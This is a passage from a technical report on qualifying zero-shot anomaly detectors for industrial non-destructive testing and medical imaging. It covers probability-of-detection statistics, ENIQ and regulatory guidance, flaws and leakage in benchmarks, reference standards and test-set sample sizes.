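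Even when a device is approved for sale, a hospital must follow separate rules on how it is used. The UK's Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require a recorded clinical evaluation of each X-ray or CT exposure, and they assign such practical tasks to an "operator", defined as a person. A hospital that wanted software to report normal X-rays on its own would have to resolve with its radiation safety regulator whether software may do this task, however sensitive the software was.

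## Qualifying a detector for safety-critical inspection

Airlines, power companies and shipowners look for hidden cracks and corrosion with ultrasound, X-rays, eddy currents and cameras. Engineers call this non-destructive testing (NDT) because it leaves the part usable. The organisation responsible for the aircraft or plant must show that an inspection is good enough for a particular part, and its regulator decides whether to accept the evidence. No agency clears inspection devices for sale as the FDA does medical devices.

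How often an airline needs to inspect depends on the smallest flaw the inspection reliably finds. Suppose a crack in a wing fitting becomes dangerous at 10 mm and takes 6,000 flights to grow there from 2 mm (the numbers are invented). If the inspection reliably finds 2 mm cracks, an airline that inspects every 3,000 flights gets two chances to catch each crack. If a new detector reliably finds only cracks longer than 5 mm, and growth from 5 mm to 10 mm takes 2,000 flights, a crack can become dangerous between two inspections. The airline can't do this calculation with an AUROC, even one of 0.98, because AUROC doesn't measure how detection varies with crack size.

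### Probability of detection

The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw, as a function of the flaw's size. To measure it, testers inspect specimens containing flaws of known size, *a*, record each flaw as a hit or a miss, and fit a curve to the results.

The usual curve follows from one assumption, that enlarging a flaw by a given percentage always multiplies the odds of finding it by the same factor. The odds are POD/(1 − POD), so the assumption amounts to odds = C·a^b1, where C and b1 are constants. Taking logarithms and writing b0 for ln(C) gives the hit/miss model:

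ln(POD/(1 − POD)) = b0 + b1·ln(a)

Solving for POD gives:

POD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1·ln(a))))

Statistical software finds the values of b0 and b1 that make the recorded hits and misses most likely. At a POD of 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% size is exp(−b0/b1). At 90% the odds are 9, so the 90% size is the 50% size multiplied by 9^(1/b1).

If the 50% size is 1 mm and b1 is 4, the 90% size is 9^(1/4), or about 1.73 mm. If b1 is 2, the curve is flatter and the 90% size is 3 mm. Two detectors can therefore find 1 mm cracks equally often but require quite different inspection intervals.

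The US Air Force has generally used a cumulative normal curve fitted to the logarithm of crack size. According to the damage-tolerance handbook on the website of the crack-growth program AFGROW, this curve and the log-odds curve are essentially indistinguishable.

Some instruments also give a signal strength, which engineers write as â ("a-hat"). Testers can then fit a line relating signal to flaw size, measure the scatter around it, and calculate how often a flaw of each size would produce a signal above the threshold. This uses more information than recording only a hit or miss. An anomaly score could serve as â, provided it rises with flaw size in a regular way.

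### The 90/95 size

The flaw size at which the fitted curve reaches 90% probability of detection (POD) is an estimate. Engineers who need a safety margin use the larger 90/95 size, at which the lower 95% confidence bound on POD reaches 90%. The gap between the two sizes narrows as testers add specimens.

A simpler test uses flaws of a single size. If the true POD were 90%, the chance of finding 29 out of 29 flaws would be 0.9^29, or about 0.047. Because this is below 5%, finding all 29 supports a POD of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Finding 28 out of 28 is not quite enough, because the chance of that is 0.052. A tester who plans to allow one miss needs 46 flaws.

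A detector with a true POD of 95% has only a 23% chance of passing the test by finding all 29 flaws, and even one with a true POD of 97.6% would fail about half the time. A vendor who reports 29 out of 29 should therefore also report how many earlier attempts failed.

The 29 trials must also be independent. Most detectors give the same image the same score every time, so running one image 29 times counts as a single trial. Photographs of one crack from 29 angles are not much better, because a crack that is easy to see from one angle is probably easy to see from another.

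The main US reference for this work is MIL-HDBK-1823A, the Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which the department validated in November 2018. According to its foreword, the handbook is for guidance only, and a contractor need not comply if someone cites it as a requirement, although it is often called a standard. A contract or regulator therefore has to set the required flaw size and probability of detection (POD). The handbook explains how to plan the experiment, make the specimens and calculate POD curves with 95% bounds. According to Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, it also covers noise analysis and the trade-off between noise and detection.

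ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), or E2862, gives the statistical procedure for analyzing hit/miss results. The resulting probability of detection applies to "a specific set of examination parameters", so changing the camera or the threshold requires new evidence. In an earlier edition, ASTM International warned that the results are valid only if the fitting procedure converges and the model adequately represents the data. A companion standard, E3023, covers signal-strength data.

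### Qualification in the European nuclear industry

A reactor operator may need to find many types of crack in a weld that only a robot can reach. Making enough flawed copies of the weld to produce a POD curve for every type would be extremely expensive. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) therefore combines a modest number of trials with a written argument. Its current methodology is the fifth issue of *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing*, published in April 2026. ENIQ wrote it for nuclear plants but considers its principles equally suitable for other industries. Naval inspection already follows ENIQ's guidelines, according to BINDT's *2022 Technique Validation and Standards Workshop Report*, while aerospace has its own established process.

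The plant operator first specifies the component, the types and sizes of defect that matter, and the performance it needs. An independent qualification body then judges the inspection against that specification. This body may be an outside organisation, an independent part of the operator's company, or a panel set up for that one job.

The written argument, called the technical justification, combines physical reasoning, computer models, laboratory results and field experience. Its most important purpose is to extend the trial results to defects that nobody tested. For example, ultrasound specialists can calculate how strongly a crack reflects sound at different angles. If an inspection finds cracks at the worst angle, the specialists can reasonably expect it to find similar cracks at easier angles.

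ENIQ uses two types of practical trial. In an open trial, the inspection team knows about the defects in the test piece and explains its results in detail to the qualification body. ENIQ prefers open trials for judging the procedure and equipment. In a blind trial, the team doesn't know where the defects are, so the trial tests how people, equipment and procedure perform together. Invigilators watch continuously, and the team may not take its data away. The test pieces normally include the "worst case" defects, which the specialists expect to be hardest to find.

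If the inspection passes, the qualification body can issue a certificate that states any limitations, for example that the inspection is good enough to detect defects but not to size them. The certificate for a procedure can remain valid indefinitely, but the qualification body has to assess every technical change to the procedure. Where regulations require qualification, the regulator still has to approve the inspection, because a certificate alone is not permission to use it.

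*A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007) describes the usual output of qualification as a statement on whether there is high confidence that the inspection will perform as required, rather than a single number. This works well when the technical argument is strong, but for a zero-shot detector the technical argument is the weakest part of the case.

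### ENIQ's guidance on machine learning

ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), still in its first issue, distinguishes four ways of using a model and concludes that all four need qualification.

| How the inspection uses the model | Who examines the data the model does not flag | What the qualification covers |
|---|---|---|
| As an independent check on a completed human analysis | The analyst | The model, because its results may influence the analyst even though the two analyses should be separate |
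| As a source of alerts while the analyst reads all the data | The analyst | The model, because its alerts influence the analyst |
| To select the areas that the analyst reads | Nobody | Mainly detection and location |
| To analyse the data alone | Nobody | Detection, location, characterisation and sizing |

The software must be frozen, meaning it no longer learns, before the trials begin. ENIQ recommends merging the open and blind trials into a single blind one, because the human operator matters less and the developers must not be able to tune the model to the test data. A qualification body might require the model to find every flaw at or above the target size. The body can also include smaller flaws to measure the model's margin.

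ENIQ expects the case for qualifying a machine-learning system to rely more on experiments than on physical reasoning. It also recommends monitoring false calls, the inspection industry's term for false alarms. A model given unfamiliar data will probably make more of them, and this increase should be noticeable before any increase in misses because an inspection offers many more chances for a false call than for a miss.

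ENIQ's detailed advice is for supervised models, which learn from labelled examples of flawed and sound material. ENIQ chose them because a developer can train them on a controlled, verifiable dataset and then freeze them. A zero-shot detector can be frozen just as easily, but its developer often can't describe the pretraining data, let alone verify it. ENIQ also mentions unsupervised models that flag anomalous signals without labelled examples, but gives no procedure for qualifying them.

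Some of the advice for supervised models is also hard to apply to training-free detectors. ENIQ suggests treating flaw types that were rare in the training data as worst cases for the model. A training-free detector has not been trained on labelled flaws from any inspection, so every flaw type would count as a worst case, and the advice doesn't help the qualification body choose which ones to include in the trial.

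The practical conditions rule out some products. If a detector runs on a vendor's server and the vendor can update the model without notice, the operator cannot show that the qualified version is still in use. Sending blind-trial images to that server would also break ENIQ's rule that trial data stay on the qualification site.

### What US regulators have tested

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in a presentation that it funds machine learning research to have a technical basis for deciding on requests to use automated analysis in plants. US nuclear inspection has its own system of performance demonstration, in which people and procedures must pass tests on flawed specimens. The industry and the NRC developed it after inspections missed flaws that later caused leaks, according to EPRI Journal, the magazine of the Electric Power Research Institute.

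*Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial system called Box on ultrasonic scans of welds between different metals. Box is a trained detector, not a zero-shot one. The researchers collected the scans by the same procedure used for its training data, so the test was fairly favourable. An experienced inspector compared each of Box's indications with the known flaws, most of which were thermal fatigue cracks.

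Box found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies a total of about 40 flaws. The 95% bounds on the detection rate ran from 81.5% to 99.2%, so the test did not establish a rate of at least 90% with high confidence. The 92.5% figure also pools flaws of different sizes, so it does not provide a 90/95 size, the flaw size that has a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence.

The false calls were a bigger problem. Precision (positive predictive value) was 0.44, so more than half of the indications that counted were false. Elen reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that a later version of the model found every flaw but made even more false calls. A plant that compared the two versions on detection alone would choose the later one without learning how much extra work its false calls create.

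The NRC has also sponsored work on detecting anomalies directly. *Anomaly Detection of Weld Flaws Using Ultrasonic B-scan Images and Autoencoder*, by Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer, studies a network that learns to reproduce its input. A poor reproduction can indicate an anomaly. Such a network trains on ultrasonic images, so it is not zero-shot if those images come from the welds it will inspect.

US rules for qualifying AI were still taking shape in early 2026. At a meeting that January, industry representatives gave a talk listed in the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) as "AI Qualification Protocol Development", and NRC staff presented their own view of machine learning in inspection. The NRC (2026) has explored matching scrutiny to risk for a related use, the continuous monitoring of equipment condition. The factors include the component's importance to safety, the consequences of failure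 and the maturity of the technology. If the agency took the same approach to flaw detection, a zero-shot detector for reactor welds would face close scrutiny on all three.

### Aviation rules on machine learning

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, a generic set of specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the EU's AI Act. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them in a team (Level 2). According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal includes both supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA had already issued more detailed guidance on both levels in the second issue of its concept paper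 on machine learning.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the first version of a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The roadmap separates AI that has stopped learning from AI that keeps learning in use, much as ENIQ does, but it sets no POD requirement for inspection software. Existing maintenance rules still require mechanics to follow the manufacturer's current instructions or use another method acceptable to the FAA, so an airline can't replace an eddy-current inspection with a zero-shot detector just because the detector did well in a trial.

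Lindgren argues in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* that engineers need statistical bounds on the performance of a military aircraft inspection before they can use it in safety decisions. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's projects combine machine learning with rules and physical models to assist inspectors. When the learned part fails, engineers can still reason about the rules and physical models, which a training-free detector doesn't have on its own.

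### How POD fits an anomaly score

The hit/miss model assumes that larger flaws are easier to find. That is usually reasonable for ultrasound, where a larger crack tends to reflect more sound. But an anomaly score is a pretrained model's estimate of how unusual an image is, and a larger flaw does not necessarily score higher. A small spot of corrosion contrasts with the clean metal around it, but corrosion that covers the whole surface may look like an ordinary dull finish.

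The fitted curve can hide a detection rate that levels off or falls as flaws get larger, because a model with a positive b1 always climbs towards 100%. Suppose that paint covers 15% of cracks and the detector misses those at every size. Its true POD then never exceeds 85% and there is no 90% size, but the software may still calculate one. Testers should plot the raw detection rate for each range of sizes, include the largest flaws they expect to meet, and reject the curve if the rate levels off or falls. A run of 29 hits at 2 mm is evidence about 10 mm flaws only if testers have first shown that detection improves with size.

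Testers also have to choose the right measure of size. A camera image shows a crack's length on the surface, but the part's strength may depend on the crack's depth. Some anomalies, such as a missing bolt or a part fitted upside down, have no useful size. For those, testers can report a detection rate and confidence bound for each kind of fault, and the 29-out-of-29 rule applies to each kind separately.

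Image size limits how small a defect a detector can find, and testers can calculate this limit in advance. The detector that Figueira and colleagues used on metal parts takes an image of 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 28 by 28 grid of patches. If the image showed a panel 500 mm square, each pixel would cover about 1.1 mm and each patch about 18 mm, so a pit 2 mm across would fill only about 1% of a patch. If the photograph were cut into 100 tiles, each 50 mm square and processed at 448 by 448 pixels, the same pit would be about 18 pixels wide, slightly wider than a patch.

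However, false calls accumulate across tiles. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of sound tiles and the errors are independent, it will flag 63% of sound panels with 100 tiles each (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). A POD figure means little without the false-call rate at the same threshold, since a detector that flags everything has a POD of 100%. The false-call rate also needs a unit, such as false calls per panel or per metre of weld. Elen and colleagues point out that a system that marks locations on a continuous scan has no natural count of true negatives, so it has no specificity in the ordinary sense.

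In one of their smaller experiments, a neural network trained for anomaly detection on ultrasonic images of one steel plate was tested on a pipe section. It caught 268 of 269 flawed images but also flagged 183 of 327 sound ones. An unsupervised method that grouped the pipe's own images by their features separated flawed from sound perfectly. That is encouraging for detectors that use no labelled flaws, but the method had a whole batch of images from the same pipe to work with. The pipe also contained only seven flaws, and hundreds of correctly classified images of seven flaws are much weaker evidence than images of hundreds of separate flaws would be.

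### Artificial flaws and the missing explanation

Real cracks of a known size are scarce, so testers often make artificial flaws by sawing the metal or eroding it with electric sparks. ENIQ asks the qualification body to judge whether such flaws give a realistic response or a conservative one, where conservative means at least as hard to detect as a real crack. Specialists can often judge this for ultrasound from the flaw's shape and surface, but they have no comparable theory for anomaly scores. A pretrained model may well give a clean, straight saw cut a higher anomaly score than a fine, branching crack.

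Elen and colleagues trained a network on a steel plate with four saw cuts and tested it on a pipe section with three thermal fatigue cracks. It missed the cracks in all 128 images that showed one, but its accuracy was still 73% because it correctly passed the 352 images without one. The change from plate to pipe may have caused some of the failure, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of artificial flaws. A zero-shot detector is not trained on saw cuts, but testers who use only saw cuts could still approve one that misses real cracks.

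A direct check is to compare the anomaly scores of even a few real flaws from retired parts with those of artificial flaws of the same size and type. If the real flaws score lower, the artificial ones are too easy to detect, and any POD curve based on them is too optimistic.

Without a technical explanation, the detector also needs more testing. In a conventional qualification, physical reasoning lets a few well-chosen defects stand for many others. Without that reasoning, detecting scratches is no reason to expect the detector to find cracks, and results under one lamp are a poor guide to results under another. Five types of flaw under three lighting conditions make 15 combinations. At 29 flaws per combination, with no misses, the trial would need 435 results to cover a single size of flaw.

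The operator can still write part of a technical justification, using physics to show that the camera resolves the smallest flaw of interest and that the lighting reveals it. The operator can also vary the angle, brightness, surface finish and text prompts one at a time to find where the scores start to change, then write those limits into the procedure. None of this explains why the model gives a crack a high score, so a qualification body would have to rely on the trials for evidence that it does and limit its certificate to conditions close to those tested.

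### Qualifying the detector only as an aid

The obvious way around these difficulties is to qualify the detector only as an aid to an inspector who still examines everything. The inspector is then as likely as before to find a flaw that the detector misses. The operator doesn't have to prove that the detector finds every kind of flaw, and may benefit when it flags something that nobody specified. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE*, which covers marine and offshore inspection among other uses, likewise leaves qualified people responsible for the outcome.

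Tools described as "aids" can carry very different levels of responsibility, though. On June 3, 2025, the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden became the first to use AI to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, according to *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, published by the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. The software screened scans of openings in the reactor vessel's head, and experts reviewed the areas it highlighted and made the final decisions. The experts can overrule a false call, but they may never look at a flaw the software missed. This matches the third of ENIQ's four uses, in which the model takes over responsibility for everything it doesn't flag. The Swedish Qualification Centre had qualified the system for this one type of inspection. A zero-shot detector would need equally specific evidence before an operator could use it this way.

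Supporters of automation reply that a full human reading wastes most of the benefit. EPRI's *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* argues that inspectors must now spread their attention evenly over mostly harmless data and would do better to concentrate on the suspicious parts. Elen and colleagues mention a possible shortage of certified analysts, and experienced inspectors also vary in performance. ASNT's *AI Will Shape the Future of NDE Data Analysis* predicts inspections designed from the start for AI, which could collect far more data than people have time to read.

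These are good reasons to develop automated inspection, but they don't make up for the lack of a measured POD for the flaws that matter. At present, the most defensible use of a zero-shot detector is as a second look. The inspector examines all the data and records the findings before seeing any flags, then checks whatever the detector has marked. This order limits the risk that inspectors come to rely on the flags, although ENIQ is right that the detector still needs qualification.

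The operator also has to show that the second look catches flaws the inspector misses. If an inspector finds 80% of flaws and the detector finds 50%, the two together find 90% if their misses are independent (1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9). If the detector finds only flaws the inspector would have found anyway, the total stays at 80% and the detector's false calls just add work. The most informative trial therefore uses flaws that inspectors have missed, and enough sound parts to measure the extra work from false calls. A certificate for this use should list the part, the camera and lighting, the software version and the tested flaws, and state that the lack of a flag does not mean an area has passed inspection.

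## Building the test set and the reference standard

To measure a detector's performance, testers need images whose true condition they already know. Public benchmarks are free and let testers compare detectors, so they can help a hospital or factory reject weak candidates. But the usual medical benchmarks are too small and too poorly documented to show that a detector is fit for use.

### What the public medical benchmarks contain

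Three collections of brain images appear in many papers on zero-shot detection. The counts come from *TokenCLIP* (2025).

| Collection | Normal images | Abnormal images | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT | 100 | 100 | Bleeding |
| Brain MRI | 98 | 155 | Tumour |
| Br35H | 1,500 | 1,500 | Tumour |

The creator of the Head CT dataset wanted to try deep learning in radiology, had no data, and "just downloaded some public images from google images", according to Baselight's *Head CT*, which copies the dataset's description from the data-sharing site Kaggle. Each slice comes from a different person, but the description omits the hospitals, the scanners, and how anyone confirmed the bleeds. Even if the slices were a random sample of patients, a detector that flagged all 100 bleeds could still have a true miss rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence.

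Researchers sometimes describe these collections incorrectly. *TokenCLIP* and Zhou and colleagues both list Head CT as a tumour dataset, but its abnormal slices show haemorrhages, as *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) states. *Bayesian Prompt Flow Learning for Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection* (2025) swaps the two class sizes for Brain MRI.

The name "Brain MRI" can also refer to two different datasets. *CLIP-AD* (2023) links it to the small Kaggle set. In *Beyond Static Anchors* (2026), it means 3,715 test images from BraTS, a research collection of brain tumour scans. *BMAD* (2023) built a benchmark of that size from BraTS, taking the normal and abnormal slices from the same group of 1,251 tumour cases. A tumour can push aside tissue on slices it doesn't reach, so these "normal" slices are a poor substitute for scans of healthy people.

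Br35H is larger, but nobody can tell how many patients it covers, because it has no patient identifiers. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found that another public set of brain MRI had 3,064 slices from only 233 patients, or about 13 each. Like repeated photographs of one crack, slices from one patient are not independent. A common approximation of how many independent images they are worth is:

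effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of images, m is the number per patient, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same patient. If Br35H also had 13 slices per patient and ρ were 0.5, its 1,500 tumour images would provide about as much information as 214 independent ones.

Better collections exist, such as the more than 25,000 head CT examinations that the Radiological Society of North America assembled from four institutions. More than 60 radiologists labelled them for bleeding and its type. A team could learn a lot from testing on these scans, but the labels cover only bleeding. The scans have also been public since 2019, so a foundation model may have trained on them.

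### Results without normal images

Some medical benchmarks have no normal images. Aqeel, Nazir and colleagues (2026) therefore give only pixel-level results for three colonoscopy datasets in *Anomaly-Aware Vision-Language Adapters for Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection*. *TokenCLIP* lists five such datasets, four of colon polyps and one of skin lesions, with 2,571 abnormal images in total.

When every test image contains a polyp, pixel-level AUROC measures whether pixels inside the polyp score higher than pixels outside it. A detector could do this well and still mark a "polyp" in every healthy colon. The detector's false-positive rate per patient is unknown, so a clinic cannot estimate how many healthy people it would send for further tests.

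Good localisation doesn't guarantee good detection. Ji and colleagues' detector beat six others in all 24 pixel-level comparisons on medical images, but its AUROC for telling chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from normal ones was only 0.648.

### Has the model already seen the test images?

The Head CT images and CLIP's training images both came from the open web, so CLIP may have been trained on some of the Head CT slices. Overlaps also arise because people combine public datasets. Vangala and colleagues found nearly half of the 253 images in the Kaggle Brain MRI set inside a larger collection of about 7,000. If a model were trained on the larger collection, its training data would include many of the images and labels in a "zero-shot" test on the Kaggle set.

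If testers have the training images, they can search them for copies of the test images. Vangala and colleagues first tried a perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for similar pictures. It wrongly flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray set that had no duplicates, because scans of the same body part look alike. They then shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels, calculated the correlation between pairs, and counted a pair as copies if the correlation was 0.98 or more. This method flagged none of the chest X-rays.

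A pixel-by-pixel comparison can miss mirrored or rotated copies. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* reports that 79% of the test images in one version of Kaggle's Brain Tumor MRI Dataset had a copy in the training data, and most of those copies were mirrored or rotated. Testers should therefore repeat the comparison with flipped and rotated versions of the images.

When the training data are secret, testers can only look for indirect signs that a model has seen the test set. Lee reasoned that if Clef-flash had seen MVTec AD, its advantage over WinCLIP should shrink on the newer MVTec AD 2. The advantage grew by 0.099 instead, but WinCLIP was close to chance on the newer benchmark, so Clef-flash only had to stay above chance to keep a lead. Clef-flash might also have seen both benchmarks.

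Lee also slightly rotated, cropped, compressed and brightened the images, since a model that had memorised them might do worse on altered copies. Clef-flash's performance fell no more than WinCLIP's. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because a model can still recognise a memorised image after a 5° rotation.

Another approach is to check whether a model does unusually well on the images it may have seen, but those images may simply be easier. Vangala and colleagues tried to measure this difference in difficulty with two zero-shot models that they assumed had not trained on the data. One was 3.5 percentage points more accurate on the duplicated images and the other was 10.1 points less accurate, so they concluded that the method did not work.

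The best protection is to collect images after the model is released and never publish them. A hospital or factory can do this easily because it produces new images every day. It should record the dates and keep the images off any server the vendor could collect them from.

### Defining normal and abnormal

The first step in building a new test set is to write down what counts as abnormal for the intended use, and this must happen before anyone sees the detector's output. Otherwise, a developer can defend nearly any false alarm by pointing to some odd feature, because almost every scan or casting has one.

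Two categories, normal and anomalous, are usually too few. On a head CT, a fresh bleed should trigger a flag, and the small calcium deposits that are common with age should not. A shunt (a tube that drains fluid from the brain) is not normal anatomy, but the radiologist probably already knows about it. The team can put such cases in a third group and report how often the detector flags them, without counting them as hits or false alarms. In a factory, the third group might include cosmetic marks that the customer accepts.

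The team then lists the abnormality types and records, for each one, the harm a miss could cause, the smallest size that matters, and how many confirmed cases it can obtain. Each dangerous type needs its own pass mark, but minor types can share one if the report also gives the result for each.

### Types that nobody listed

The test set for a detector meant to find unexpected abnormalities needs to include some that the detector was not tuned for. The team can do this by holding out whole types of abnormality. For example, it might use bleeds and tumours to choose the text phrases and threshold, and keep every fracture and abscess for the final test.

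The number of held-out types matters as much as the number of cases. Suppose a team tested ten types chosen at random from all the relevant ones, and the detector's true sensitivity was at least 80% for each. The team could conclude with 95% confidence that the detector reaches 80% sensitivity for at least 74% of relevant types, because if the proportion were 74%, the chance of all ten reaching it would be about 5% (0.74^10). The team would not know which types, if any, fall short. In practice, teams choose types for which they can find cases, so this conclusion is optimistic.

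Public medical sets rarely allow such a test. *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* lists eight types of defect for the cables in MVTec AD but only one type each for Brain MRI and Head CT. NOVA is an exception, with 281 rare conditions. In *Enhancing Brain MRI Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with ROI Rethink* (2026), a general-purpose model located 55% of the abnormalities in a test set drawn partly from stroke and tumour collections, but 37% of those in NOVA. The images also came from different sources, so rarity may not explain the whole drop.

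The other way to build a test set is to include every patient or part that arrives during a fixed period. This consecutive sample contains abnormalities that nobody thought to list, in their natural proportions, but it will still miss most of the very rare ones. If a condition affects one patient in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including a case. Teams with enough resources should use both methods.

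### Choosing sites and equipment

The test images should come from the kinds of hospital, scanner, camera and production line named in the intended use. Each source should supply both normal and abnormal cases. If all the tumour scans came from a specialist hospital and all the normal scans from a local clinic, a detector could separate them by contrast or framing without recognising the tumours.

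Asare (2026) points out in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* that Br35H causes this problem in the larger Kaggle collection, because it supplies almost all the images without tumours. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on file properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. It distinguished "tumour" from "no tumour" with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.959, compared with 0.967 for ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network that used the scans themselves.

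A training-free detector doesn't learn this shortcut from the collection, but differences in image quality between the sources can still affect its anomaly scores. Testers can run the same file-property check on their own test set in minutes. If the check separates normal from abnormal cases much better than chance, they should collect more balanced data.

### Fixing the reference standard

For scans, the reference standard is often a panel of radiologists who read each case independently, without seeing the detector's score. If each of three readers is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). The real gain is smaller, because readers tend to find the same cases difficult.

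Raw agreement can make a panel seem more reliable than it is. Suppose two radiologists each call 5% of scans abnormal and agree on 95% of all scans. They would agree on 90.5% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With observed agreement of 0.95 and chance agreement of 0.905, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.47, which is only moderate agreement. The team should decide in advance who settles disputes. It should keep the disputed cases in the test set, since removing them would leave only the easy ones, and report results with and without them.

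Small errors in the reference standard matter most when abnormalities are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a tumour. If the panel finds all 100 but also wrongly labels 1% of the others as abnormal, it adds 99 false tumours. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 real ones and appear to have a sensitivity of about 50%. In a consecutive sample, a second panel should therefore review at least the cases where the detector and the first panel disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree. Reviewing only the disagreements would favour the detector.

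Radiologists can't label abnormalities they don't see. *Exploring Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection with CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2024) used scans from 165 patients on which neuroradiologists had checked the outlines of brain metastases. Such outlines are good evidence about visible tumours, but an early tumour that every reader overlooks is labelled as normal tissue.

Biopsy can settle whether a suspicious area is cancer, but doctors can't justify taking tissue from people whose scans look normal. For those patients, the team can check medical records after a fixed period, perhaps a year. If the period is too short, the team will miss slow-growing disease, and if it is too long, they will count some disease that developed after the scan.

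Whether a patient gets the more accurate test must not depend on the detector's output. If doctors biopsy only flagged patients and assume that everyone else is healthy, they will never discover the detector's misses, and its measured sensitivity will be 100%.

Engineers have an advantage here because they can cut a part open. Sectioning destroys the part, so they should record all the images first. They should then section the flagged parts and a random sample of the unflagged ones. X-ray CT can reduce the number of parts they destroy, if they have checked it against sectioned parts.

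### Separating tuning data from test data

The team needs one set of images for choosing phrases, preprocessing and the threshold, and another that it doesn't use until the final evaluation. Lee made such choices on 30% of each benchmark's test images and registered the hypotheses and decision rules for every experiment in advance, precautions that are rare in papers on zero-shot detection.

All the images of one patient have to stay on the same side of the split. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 test images in the larger Kaggle collection to known patients, and 192 of those images had another slice from the same patient in the training data. Manufactured parts from the same production batch likewise have to stay together, because they often share a fault.

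It is less clear how much overlap inflates the scores. Vangala and colleagues removed 460 near-copies from the test set, and the average balanced accuracy changed by less than 0.01. Asare removed shared patients as well as near-copies from a version of the same collection, and the accuracy of six models fell from about 95% to about 91%. The shared patients may explain the drop, or the remaining images may have been harder. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) also found higher scores when researchers split data by image, but couldn't establish why.

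Someone outside the development team should hold the final test set, run the frozen detector on it and log every run. Repeated attempts inflate results even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, on 100 abnormal cases. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 95% or 96% by luck. In practice, the versions would share many errors, which would reduce the inflation but not remove it. If the detector fails and the developer changes it, the next attempt needs new cases.

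### Setting pass marks and working out the sample size

If the detector flags 133 of 140 abnormal cases, its measured sensitivity is 95%. Aidoc had about 140 positive scans for each finding. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 90.0% to 98.0%. If the true sensitivity were at the lower limit, the chance of 133 or more detections would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper limit, the chance of 133 or fewer would be 2.5%. The true miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

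Before rounding, the lower limit is 89.97%. The Wilson interval, another standard method, gives 90.04%. If the pass mark is a lower limit above 90%, the detector passes only with the Wilson interval. The team therefore has to specify both the pass mark and the interval method before the test.

The test set also has to be large enough to allow for bad luck. Under the exact method, a detector with a true sensitivity of 95% has only a 45% chance of passing this mark with 140 cases, and nearly an 80% chance with about 240. The problem grows with the number of types. If a detector has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing them all.

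For a life-threatening abnormality, the team may want to show that the miss rate is below 1%. The reasoning behind the 29-out-of-29 rule applies, with 0.99 in place of 0.9:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The detector must therefore find all 299 anomalies. If the plan allows one miss, the test set needs 473 anomalies. Even a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of finding all 299.

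The test set needs 299 separate patients or flaws for each dangerous type of anomaly, so most teams will have to make a weaker claim for the rarer types and say so in the labelling.

### What an enriched test set can estimate

If 1% of patients have the abnormality, a team would need about 29,900 consecutive patients to find 299 who have it. Most teams instead build an enriched test set, in which about half the patients have the abnormality. With 299 patients who have it and 299 who don't, the whole set would have 598.

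An enriched set can give good estimates of sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, because none of them depends directly on how common the abnormality is. But the selected cases have to resemble those the detector will be used on. Hospitals often find abnormal scans by searching old reports, which leaves out everything the original radiologist missed. The set then has too many obvious cases, so the measured sensitivity is too high. Similarly, choosing only very clean normal scans makes the measured specificity too high. It is better to choose at random within each type and to add missed cases that doctors discovered later.

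An enriched set can't directly estimate measures that depend on prevalence, such as positive predictive value or the number of flags per day. For example, *Bayesian Prompt Flow Learning for Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection* rebuilt KSDD2, an industrial dataset, from all 356 defective images and an equal number of normal ones. About 11% of the original 3,335 images were defective. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 90% on the rebuilt set and 52% on the original.

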